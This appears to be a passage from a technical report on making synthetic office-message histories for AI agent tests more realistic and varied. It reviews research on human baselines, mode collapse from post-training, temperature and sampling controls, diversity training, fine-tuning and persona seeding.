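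Even with a good baseline, results can mislead if the measure doesn't capture the similarities people notice. When eight people compared 90 pairs of answers, their ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.417 with embedding similarity and 0.606 with a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence. Their ratings of similarity in form, such as length and the use of lists, had a correlation of 0.140 with embedding similarity, too weak to distinguish from chance. The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models from five families fell by 10 per cent when measured by embeddings but rose by 9.6 per cent when measured by sentence matching.

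### Why crowdsourced human answers are hard to trust

To get a human baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three requests that the models had also answered. They suspected that language models had written most of these answers, so they left the results out of their analysis.

Their experience may be common on some platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants and looked for signs that people had used a language model. The share of answers with such signs ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, two services researchers use to recruit people for small online tasks. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced the problem, but the remaining data weren't necessarily better.

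Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed model-written answers. More were probably affected, because some of the others may not have looked, and 60 per cent of the researchers with more than five years' experience had noticed such answers. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions did not forbid.

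If chatbots wrote most of the "human" answers, the baseline will look about as uniform as the models, and a narrow generator will seem normal. Filtering can cause the opposite error. More than half of the 44 researchers excluded answers they suspected. Their common warning signs included an AI-like style and answers from different workers that closely resembled each other. But some people write blandly, and many people have the same idea. Deleting answers because they resemble one another leaves a human sample that is more varied than people really are, which makes any model look narrow by comparison.

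Researchers therefore need evidence other than how a text reads to show that a person wrote it. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which show whether somebody typed an answer gradually or pasted it in. Researchers can also watch people write, or use text written before ChatGPT became available in late 2022.

### A baseline for the office histories

The laboratory's generator works from a description of a user, a job and a period, rather than a single short request, and the real records should match that description. If a synthetic history follows an accounts clerk in a firm of six people, it should be compared with the records of real clerks in small firms over the same number of months. Compared with records from lawyers, teachers and engineers, the synthetic clerks' histories would look narrow simply because they all cover the same job.

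Synthetic messages four times as long as real ones are unrealistic, and the laboratory should report that as a separate fault. It should then match the lengths of the two sets before comparing their wording or meaning.

It is hard to find text that has both the right genre and a known origin. Office emails from before late 2022 are almost certainly human-written, but they are addressed to colleagues, and people write differently when they instruct an AI assistant. Recent logs of users' messages to an AI agent have the right genre, but some will include text pasted from a chatbot.

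For the laboratory's purpose, the recent logs are still the better baseline. A synthetic history should resemble what an agent would receive at work, which now includes AI-written text. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that whether such text is a problem depends on the study's aim. It would be a serious problem if the laboratory wanted to claim that its histories were as varied as human writing, or if it had paid people to invent office messages and they had used a chatbot.

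With matched records, the laboratory can compare whole distributions instead of using a fixed threshold such as 0.8. Suppose 5 per cent of the pairs of real histories have a similarity above 0.85. If the synthetic set is about as varied, roughly 5 per cent of its pairs should also exceed 0.85. If 30 per cent do, the synthetic set contains too many near-copies. The laboratory should make the same comparison for the least similar pairs.

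The laboratory should also compare how often the most common main event appears in the synthetic and real histories. If that event is a quarrel with a client in 40 per cent of the synthetic histories and 15 per cent of the real ones, the generator probably overuses it. The laboratory can be surer of this if it has more real histories. With 20, a share of 15 per cent is three histories, which is compatible with a true share of about 3 to 38 per cent. With 100, the range would be roughly 9 to 24 per cent.

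Each score should then appear with its baseline. For example, the laboratory might report a mean similarity of 0.78 between its synthetic histories, against 0.71 between 60 real histories from the same kinds of job, with similar message lengths and scored with the same embedding model. Readers can then judge whether the comparison is fair.

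## Choosing the generating model and its temperature

If a comparison with real records shows that the synthetic histories are too alike, the laboratory can change the model, the temperature or the prompt. A new model or temperature helps only if it addresses the cause of the similarity. Base models write less varied text than their training data, and post-training usually reduces the variety much further. Raising the temperature flattens the probability distribution that training leaves, which makes mistakes more likely as well as good alternatives.

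### Base models and their training data

Wu and Farnia used conditional entropy to compare three families of open base models with their training data. They gave a model three tokens from a training passage, had it write the next two, and compared these with the two that actually followed. Over 20,000 passages, the real continuations had an effective number of 339, while those of OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, had 297, which is 12 per cent lower. The other two families fell about 8 per cent short. A newer OLMo with seven billion parameters also fell 12 per cent short, so size alone doesn't seem to close the gap.

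Two tokens provide much less context than an office history. When OLMo wrote 64 tokens, the shortfall was 6 per cent given 8 tokens of the passage and under 4 per cent given 32. More context leaves fewer sensible ways to continue, so there is less variety to lose.

Some of the missing variety was in ordinary details, such as which countries the text mentioned. The effective number of countries was 54 in the real continuations and only 42 in the model's. At a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, the UK and the United States made up about 40 per cent of the countries mentioned, compared with 13 per cent in the real text.

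### How human ratings narrow a model's output

When developers post-train a model on human ratings, a separate reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of variety to the raters themselves. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so when two answers are equally good, raters may give the more typical one a higher score. The reward for an answer y is then

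r(y) = u(y) + α × ln p(y)

Here u(y) is how useful answer y really is, and p(y) is the probability that the base model assigns to y, which serves as a measure of how typical y is. The number α is the strength of the raters' bias towards typical text.

Training for reward alone can push a model into strange text, so developers also penalise it for moving away from the base model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

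where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that MAUVE also uses, and β is the strength of the penalty. The trained probabilities that maximise this are proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Putting the biased reward into that expression gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, an exponent greater than 1 whenever raters favour typical text.

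Suppose a base model is generating the main event in an office worker's month. The event is a quarrel with a client 40 per cent of the time, a missed deadline 30 per cent, a new colleague 20 per cent and an office move 10 per cent. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the power is 3. The cubes of the four shares are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so the new shares are 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. The effective number of events falls from 3.6 to 2.4. In 200 histories, the office move would be the main event about twice instead of 20 times, even though no rater thought it was worse than a quarrel.

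To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still found the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when they used one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 when they used another.

Some of this apparent bias could be good judgement, because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. The estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They don't give the power for any particular model, because they measure typicality per token while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, and because β depends on the developer.

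Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model with more data would only learn it more exactly.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Preference ratings can't be the whole explanation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested models on random choices whose correct probabilities were known. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

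Each model's score is its total variation distance from the target, the share of probability that would have to move for its answers to match the target distribution. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.3. On five such tasks, the base models of three families averaged 0.19 or 0.20, and their post-trained versions averaged 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. The version that averaged 0.45 was a Mistral model that, according to public descriptions, was trained on example answers but not on preference ratings.

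They could test OLMo-2 at every stage of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preference pairs and 0.442 after training with rewards for checkable answers. About two fifths of the increase came before any preference data. Extra training in itself wasn't responsible, since a Qwen base model trained on trillions more tokens, but not trained to follow instructions, scored slightly better than the original.

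In another test, Jang and colleagues took the difference between a base model's weights and its post-trained weights and added varying amounts of it back to the base. The more they added, the more often the model gave its most common answer, and adding 125 per cent of the difference made its answers less varied than those of the released version. This is strong evidence that post-training itself caused the loss of variety, at least in the two small models they tested.

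The chat format is another cause of reduced diversity. Chat software wraps every request in markers that show who is speaking, and Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make answers to open-ended requests less varied, even at high temperatures.

Yet the model retains much of the information about variety. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out a whole distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or a table of probabilities, the average distance from the target was 0.03. Eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time gave distances between 0.43 and 0.52, including prompts that named the bias or took the model through a sampling procedure step by step. That procedure needs a random number, and the model's random numbers are themselves biased. On 100 opinion-survey questions, a single description of the distribution of answers was 0.22 away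 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people.

The laboratory therefore shouldn't ask a model 200 times to "choose a typical event". It can count how often each event occurs in real records, or have a model estimate these frequencies in one reply, and then use a random-number generator to choose the event for each history. This corrects how often missed deadlines occur, but the model may still write nearly the same missed deadline every time.

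### Are newer models more varied?

The studies of this question appear to conflict, partly because they measure different things. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) sorted models into nine groups by release date and compared answers from different companies' models. One test was the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects and tells the models to be as original as possible. The average embedding distance between companies' answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. It also fell for a set of open-ended chat requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 runs that varied which models represented each company.

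Qiu and colleagues found opposite trends in embeddings and sentence matching, and the models' wording and conversational habits also moved further apart. Answers can become more similar overall while their details diverge. For example, two models might both advise sending a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, but one might suggest waiting seven days and the other telephoning the accounts department.

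The vocabulary results in *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) don't establish whether newer models are more varied, because answer length affects both the number of distinct words and the type-token ratio. Models from 2026 used noticeably more distinct words than models from 2024, but they also wrote longer answers. The terse older models had the highest type-token ratios.

Qiu and colleagues found that individual models repeated themselves more between 2024 and 2026 on most of their 25 measures, which is the most relevant result for a laboratory that uses one generator. The laboratory has good reasons to want a recent model, since writing a six-month history requires remembering facts over a long span and following a plan carefully. But it shouldn't expect a newer model to be more varied, and the trend between companies suggests that mixing models may add less variety in main ideas than it once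 did.

### What temperature changes

Temperature, written T, changes each token's probability p to

p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature raises them to a power above 1, the same operation as the sharpening in the typicality-bias formula. In the example, sharpening changed the shares of the office worker's events from 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to 64, 27, 8 and 1. If each event were a single token, a temperature of 3 would restore the original shares exactly, and a temperature of 2 would raise the office move's share from 1 per cent to about 6.

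A real event takes many tokens to write, and the temperature applies to all of them, including those where only one choice makes sense. If a higher temperature raises the chance of each token being wrong from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that a 100-token message has no wrong tokens falls from 90 to 37 per cent.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of temperature mathematically. It distinguishes precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of real text that the model can cover. Grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most points in a sentence, but a language model gives every token some probability. Raising the temperature moves probability to the impossible tokens as well as to good ones that had too little. In the simplified case the paper analyses, recall typically rises with temperature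 at first, then falls below its level at T = 1. At a very high temperature, the output can therefore be more random but cover less of what people write.

No usable temperature can fix severe collapse. The gap between two options, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. Jang and colleagues found gaps ranging from 3.75 to over 16 nats between a model's most likely answer and the next. At 14 nats, the odds of the less likely answer are about 1 in 1.2 million. Temperature divides the gap, so T = 2 leaves 7 nats and odds of about 1 in 1,100. Getting a 70/30 split would mean shrinking the gap to 0.85 nats, which needs a temperature of about 17, but the service they used allows at most 2. At 17, even a nonsensical token 30 nats behind the most likely one would have about a sixth of its probability, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

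Raising the temperature works better when the gap is smaller. At 3.75 nats, going from a temperature of 1 to 2 improves the odds from about 1 in 43 to 1 in 6.5. If its generator reports token probabilities, the laboratory can check the size of the gap by asking the model to name the main event of a history and comparing the probability of the top answer with those of the others.

### Tests of temperature

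When Wu and Farnia raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, its output had the same conditional entropy as the training data, but some of that variety came from text unlike the real text. About 7 per cent of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations, and the output was less predictable than the real text when measured by a separate language model.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a text's novelty as the harmonic mean of its quality and its originality, the share of its word sequences that don't occur in the training data. A text that scores 0.8 for originality and 0.2 for quality gets 0.32 for novelty, so original nonsense scores low. They ran the base version of OLMo-7B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 on stories, lines of poetry and practical puzzles. Originality kept rising with temperature, but novelty rose and then fell as quality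 dropped. The best temperature differed between the three tasks, so a setting that suits stories may not suit office emails.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect of temperature on style. Models continued human texts in English and Czech, mostly at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the same model usually had a similar style at both. There were exceptions, including an older model that imitated English style very well at 1 but very badly at 0. The benchmark measures how far the average text departs from human style, so it could miss a change in how much the texts differ from one another. It also didn't test temperatures above 1.

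The most direct comparison for someone choosing between a new model and a new setting comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. An ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts. At a temperature of 0.8, the average distance between stories was 0.116, and at 1.2 it was 0.138. A version trained for diversity scored 0.215 at 0.8, well above the ordinary model's best result. Human stories scored 0.297. (The study's scale gives half the usual cosine distance.)

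These results, and Tevet and Berant's finding that temperature mostly changed the wording of older models' responses, suggest a modest role for temperature. It makes sense to start at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and to try a few nearby values on the same plans, measuring the variety of events as well as wording.

### Min-p and other sampling controls

Software can also discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 per cent. This protects quality but reduces variety somewhat. In Wu and Farnia's test, it lowered OLMo's effective number from 297 to 287. A laboratory that wants more varied histories should check whether its software applies such a filter by default.

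Min-p sets the cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. With a setting of 0.1, it drops every token less than a tenth as likely as that one. If the most likely token has a probability of 50 per cent, the cut-off is 5 per cent, and if it has 4 per cent, the cut-off is 0.4 per cent. The cut-off is therefore higher when the model strongly favours one continuation and lower when many are plausible, which should make higher temperatures safer.

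Zhang and colleagues list min-p among the methods that improve diversity, but its benefits are disputed. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical 2025 reanalysis by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch. Min-p also failed to restore variety in the Artificial Hivemind study.

This is probably because min-p only removes tokens, so any gain has to come from the higher temperature it makes tolerable. If one answer trails the most likely one by 14 nats, a temperature of 2 gives it about a thousandth of the most likely answer's probability, and a min-p setting of 0.1 would then remove it.

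Another approach is to generate several candidates and choose among them afterwards. Wu and Farnia had OLMo write ten continuations of each passage, then gave more weight to the underrepresented ones while staying close to the original mix. On 1,000 answers to a prompt about a vibrant city in North America, the method reduced Toronto's share from 21 to 18 per cent, raised Miami's from 2 to 5, and increased the effective number of answers from 13 to 17. Only about 2 per cent of the reweighted text fell outside the range of the real continuations, compared with 7 per cent of the text generated at the high temperature. But the reweighted text was more predictable than real text.

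The laboratory could do this with outlines, which take much less compute to generate than full histories. But the method is limited to events that the model has already produced. If an office move appears in 1 per cent of outlines, about 90 per cent of batches of ten outlines will contain none.

### Training a model for diversity

The diversity-trained model in the short-story study, called DivLM, began as a base model. The researchers trained it further on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then added 60 per cent of the weight change that turns the base model into an assistant, which gave it most of the assistant's ability to follow instructions. Adding the whole change would also have given it much of the assistant's narrowness.

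In the last stage, the model wrote ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts. A story earned a reward for following the prompt, reaching an ending and leaving out remarks to the user. A story that did well enough on these earned more for helping to spread the ten stories evenly over genres, styles and tones, and for using names that the other stories didn't. The average set of ten stories covered 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9 for the ordinary model. The share of complete stories rose from 73 to 98 per cent.

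*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other training methods. One keeps good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and the other trains on many valid answers to the same request. Verine and colleagues change the basic training objective to favour recall, so that the model is not already narrow when the temperature is lowered to improve quality.

Such training can go badly wrong. One rival method in the short-story study produced slightly more distance between stories than DivLM did, but fewer than 2 per cent of its stories counted as complete. The researchers cut stories off at 700 tokens, which may have disadvantaged methods that produce longer ones.

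DivLM's definition of success is also poorly suited to value-drift experiments. It rewards an even mix of humorous, sombre and neutral stories, but most office messages are probably neutral. A generator that made a third of them sombre would score well for diversity but misrepresent office life.

### Fine-tuning on real text

A model can learn the right amount of variety from examples of what it should imitate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. The model is too narrow if this ratio is above 1 and too varied, which they call over-dispersion, if it is below 1. For the four office events, sharpening raises the chance of a match from 30 to 49 per cent, a ratio of 1.6.

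In one study, four post-trained models of two to four billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys, with each model told to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more real answers, all four came within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey.

Fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples was unreliable. The fourth model started close to the human level, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey before more data brought it back down. With few examples, a model can put too much weight on the answers they happen to contain.

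Before fine-tuning, two of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested wrote computer programs with more varied structures than human programmers did. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level, making those two less varied and the other two more varied. The laboratory should therefore measure its generator's diversity before trying to increase it, since raising the temperature of a model that is already too varied would move it further from the human level.

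Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and people's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that imitates the whole distribution closely enough must therefore have about the right variety. Imitating it that closely is fairly easy for a survey question with five options, but would be much harder for six months of messages, where the number of possible histories is practically unlimited.

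### Choosing a generator for the office histories

A base model avoids the losses from post-training, and in English it can imitate style very well. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style in the stylistic benchmark. But the laboratory would have to prompt a base model with sample messages instead of instructions, and check that it kept to the planned events. Most base models in that benchmark were unusable in Czech, where they repeated fragments or switched to English. A base model's output is also lower in quality. Padmakumar and colleagues gave OLMo-7B five examples of each task, and GPT-4o scored the base version's stories 0.77 out of 1 for quality and the post-trained version's 0.85. For the practical puzzles, the scores were 0.46 and 0.62.

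In the same comparison, the post-trained model's text was more original than the base model's. This doesn't contradict the evidence of collapse, because each model wrote only one answer per prompt. A model can write something that isn't in its training data and then write nearly the same thing when given the same prompt again.

Using several post-trained models is easier and requires no training. Qiu and colleagues' average distances of 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models give a rough idea of the benefit. If two models each write half of the histories, about half of all pairs come from the same model, so the average distance is about 0.139. With five models it is 0.161, and adding more similar models cannot raise it above 0.176, so most of the gain comes from the first few. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) trains a router, a program that picks a model for each prompt.

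With a mixture of models, there are more prompts to adjust and more output to check, and each model has its own style. Each model should write the same share of the conflict histories as of the neutral ones. Otherwise the agent under test might respond to one model's style, and the laboratory would mistake this for a response to conflict.

Training a model for diversity requires hardware and a list of the differences that matter. DivLM's training ran on one to four high-end processors, which many laboratories can afford, but its models had at most nine billion parameters and its stories were only a few hundred words long. The laboratory would need a separate research project to replace the even mix of genres and tones with the frequencies in its real records, and then show that the method works on long histories.

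Fine-tuning on real text is the most direct approach to realism, but it requires the private records that synthetic histories are meant to replace. The model may also reproduce names or whole messages from them. Suppose the laboratory has permission to use 60 real histories with 1,300 messages each. That gives it 78,000 examples of how people write to an office assistant, but only 60 examples of how six months of work unfold. Fine-tuning might therefore make the messages more realistic without making the plots more varied. The laboratory must also keep some of the 60 histories out of the training set, because comparing the model's output with histories it was trained on would make the model look better than it is.

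Most laboratories can sensibly start by having a program draw the events, including the dull recurring ones, at the rates found in real records, and dividing the writing among three or four capable post-trained models at a temperature of 1. If the pilot histories have realistic events but their messages sound too alike, fine-tuning an open model on real messages is worth the cost. If the events unfold the same way each time, the laboratory should work on the plans and prompts before paying for training.

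## Seeding the generator with personas and prompts

A generator that receives the same prompt 200 times can vary its output only through random sampling, which often changes little. Persona seeding varies the prompt by adding a different character description for each text. For example, "Write a message to an office assistant" might become "Write a message to an office assistant from a bookkeeper who distrusts spreadsheets".

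### From PersonaHub to current practice

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built PersonaHub, the best-known collection of such descriptions, from web pages (*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*). They showed a language model a page and asked who would be likely to read, write or like it. A clinical guideline on giving children injections, for example, led to a paediatric nurse. To include people who leave few traces on the web, they also asked who would have a close relationship with each persona, which led from the nurse to a chronically ill child. They repeated this step six times, then removed any persona whose similarity to another was above 0.9. Just over a billion remained, most one or two sentences long.

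To use a persona, you insert it into the request. When Ge and colleagues asked for a maths problem using the persona of a moving-company driver, the model wrote a question about whether a truck needs to refuel. With a chemical kinetics researcher, it wrote one about the speed of a reaction. Even in these showcase examples, the persona changed the topic more than the form, since both problems open with a named character and their job ("John, a moving company driver" and "Dr. Smith, a chemist").

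Later projects added more detail and more control over the whole population. *DeepPersona* (2025) fills in attributes from a list of hundreds compiled from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Persona Generators* (2026) first sets how the population should vary, then expands each person's background, so the model has less opportunity to invent the same typical person repeatedly. It aims to cover the range of possible people, including rare ones, rather than match how common each kind is.

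The closest parallel to the office histories is *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor applications over long periods. Its developers had models write 100 personas and 201 other entities, then used them to fill ten simulated applications, including an email client, so that each person has the same identity across applications.

### How much variety personas add

Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether personas add the variety users expect. They compared two sets of instructions that people wrote for chatbots with two sets that models wrote from PersonaHub personas. The persona-based sets were less varied on all five measures. Their self-repetition scores were 5.73 and 6.96, compared with 2.95 and 4.10 for the human sets. The four sets came from different projects, so differences in subject or length may explain part of the gap.

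In a second experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues gave two models 100 creative-writing requests with no persona, a detailed persona or a short one. They made the short personas by keeping only the first clause, so "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". They also ran each version with an instruction to keep to about the length of a human answer. Lower scores in this table mean more variety:

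| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B: compression ratio | Llama-3.3-70B: self-repetition | DeepSeek-V3: compression ratio | DeepSeek-V3: self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 1.89 | 2.36 | 0.86 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 0.52 | 2.29 | 0.11 |
| Short persona, length limit | 2.51 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
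| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 0.68 | 2.20 | 0.09 |

The human answers had a compression ratio of 2.51 and a self-repetition score of 0.55. Personas made the output of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than Llama, more varied on both measures. With Llama, they slightly reduced the compression ratio but increased self-repetition. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help only in larger models, and that short personas work as well as detailed ones. The length limit affected self-repetition far more than any persona did.

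These scores measure only wording. A separate score for similarity in meaning hardly changed when the researchers added personas, staying at 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3 and rising from 0.57 to 0.58 for Llama. Personas also made the lengths of DeepSeek-V3's answers more uniform. The researchers paired personas with requests at random, so some pairings made little sense, and better-matched personas might have a larger effect.

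The longer the request, the more similar the answers written with detailed and short personas were. Kambhatla and colleagues attribute this to detailed instructions overriding the persona. The correlation was only 0.36, but the same problem could affect the office histories, whose prompts will contain long plans of events. A two-sentence character description could have little influence on a message when the rest of the prompt specifies what happens in it.

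Personas did better in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), where they increased the variety of vocabulary in every model tested. The task was to write harmful comments for online discussions, to test moderation systems. Without a persona, GPT-4o often refused, and refusals tend to sound alike, so part of GPT-4o's gain came from refusing less often.

### Varying the form of a message

The kind of description matters too. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write searches for a British used-car website. Each model was given the same facts, such as a make and a maximum price, in nine kinds of prompt. Some prompts supplied a personality, others adjectives such as "reliable", and others specified a form, such as a bare noun phrase, a fragment or a full question. The researchers chose forms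 at frequencies taken from an earlier study of real web searches.

Adding a personality or adjectives to the prompt barely changed the variety of word pairs. Specifying the form raised average variety more, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 became much more varied. Three models stayed close to their usual phrasing, and one became more repetitive. Overall, specifying the form brought the text closer to 15,304 searches by the site's real users. The plain prompt scored 902 on the study's measure of distance, where lower is closer. Adding only a personality raised the score to 927, making the searches slightly less realistic. Specifying only the form lowered it to 842, and combining the two lowered it to 822.

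Even so, the synthetic searches averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Nearly half of the real searches had one or two words, compared with under 1 per cent of the synthetic ones. Most personas describe who someone is but not how they type, and the generator seems to default to full sentences for everyone.

Varying the form also caused some models to lose facts. A search for a car "under £5,000" might keep the number but lose "under", leaving it unclear whether £5,000 is the buyer's maximum or minimum. The researchers trained small programs to recover the facts from the searches, then examined 927 searches that every program had got wrong. A panel of three models judged that 38 to 42 per cent of those written with a specified form were unfaithful to the facts, compared with 28 per cent of those written with a personality alone. These were the hardest cases, so the error rate in the whole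 set is probably much lower. In an office history, the same kind of error could turn a complaint that the plan requires into an ordinary request.

### How added detail can tilt a corpus

A corpus is tilted if its content leans in one direction compared with real life, and adding variety can make the tilt worse. Suppose 70 per cent of real users' messages are neutral, 20 per cent annoyed and 10 per cent cheerful, which gives an effective number of 2.2 moods. If the generator's personas produce messages that are 35 per cent neutral, 35 per cent cheerful, 25 per cent grateful and 5 per cent annoyed, the effective number rises to 3.4. The generated corpus is more varied, but its share of annoyed messages is only a quarter of the share among real users.

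Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied this kind of tilt on a large scale. They used six open models to create about a million personas of Americans, with four levels of model-written detail:

- The first level used no language model. The researchers drew each person's age, sex, race and state from census data that record how these attributes occur together.
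- At the second level, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from the census's own categories.
- At the third level, it added open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
- At the fourth level, it wrote a free description of the person, starting from the census facts.

The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state and had models answer survey questions as those people would, including how they would vote in the 2024 presidential election. Personas with only census facts came closest to the real result. As model-written detail increased, the simulated vote moved steadily to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free-form descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state.

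A model also cast the votes, so its own politics may have affected them at every level. But that would apply to the census-only personas too, so it can't by itself explain why the results changed as the descriptions grew. The vote also moved left in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were probably in the models' training text. The pattern persisted when each model voted on behalf of the other models' personas, and prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election, so the direction of the tilt depends on the model.

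With more model-written detail, the simulated people's preferences also shifted on questions outside elections. They increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with these, but they did for 500 questions from national opinion surveys, where the accuracy of the simulated answers also depended on the level of detail.

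The descriptions suggest a cause. An automatic measure of sentiment found that personas became more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. Common words in the free descriptions included "love", "proud", "family" and "community", while words about hardship were absent, even though the prompt had asked for "detailed and unbiased" personas.

Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the added detail made their personas more varied. Their results show the tilt, and the moods example shows why a diversity score might miss it. For the office histories, the personas' positivity is a more direct problem than their politics. A user described only in terms of pride and community spirit may be less likely to shout at an assistant, or more likely to apologise afterwards.

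### Does the source of the detail matter?

Seven months later, a study reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that detailed, realistic profiles reduce a model's bias. They had DeepSeek-V3 take a standard personality test as each of 600 characters, and compared the average traits at different ages with those of real people. They repeated this under four conditions and calculated the distance between the simulated and human results:

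| Character profiles | Distance from human results |
|---|---|
| Census-style facts expanded by the model | 70.25 |
| Same profiles, with instructions to answer the test honestly | 63.45 |
| Profiles the model wrote in the style of a novelist | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters created by human authors | 23.75 |

The two studies agree about ordinary model-written profiles. In the first condition, the characters were too agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, which Bai and colleagues call an "overly positive" bias. Their largest improvement came with human-created characters, while Li and colleagues added only model-written detail and got worse results. Much of the disagreement could therefore be due to who wrote the detail.

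Model authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the novelist-style profiles were also written by a model and still did better than the standard ones. Their prompt specified at least 2,000 words and characters with memories, fears and relationships, which may have restored some of the difficulties that ordinary profiles omit. The improvement was uneven, with the error falling from 32 to 10 for neuroticism but rising from 21 to 31 for extraversion.

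The comparison with fictional characters is also hard to interpret. A model may have learned about a famous character from its training text, whatever the profile contains. The profiles in the four conditions differed in source, length and style at once, and all the results came from one model. A better test would use two profiles of equal length for each real person, one written by people who know them and one by a model given only the basic facts.

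*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what models add. The researchers gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent the person behind each set. GPT-4o made 99 per cent of these people white and about 0.1 per cent conservative. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score on a scale called psychoticism, the share of non-binary people rose from 29 to 89 per cent. A model given one trait may therefore fill in others by stereotype. The original answers were themselves simulations based on a group of mostly female students, so even a perfect model wouldn't have reproduced the general population, but that hardly explains why so few of the invented people were conservative.

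Drawing persona facts from real data prevents a model from inventing a skewed population, but the model can still misjudge how those people would behave. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to eight facts about real American survey respondents, such as age, religion and occupation, and asked the models to predict each person's answers. Adding these facts lowered one model's accuracy from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent and raised the other's from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent. The largest changes tended to be in groups with few respondents.

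### Drawing attributes and documents from real data

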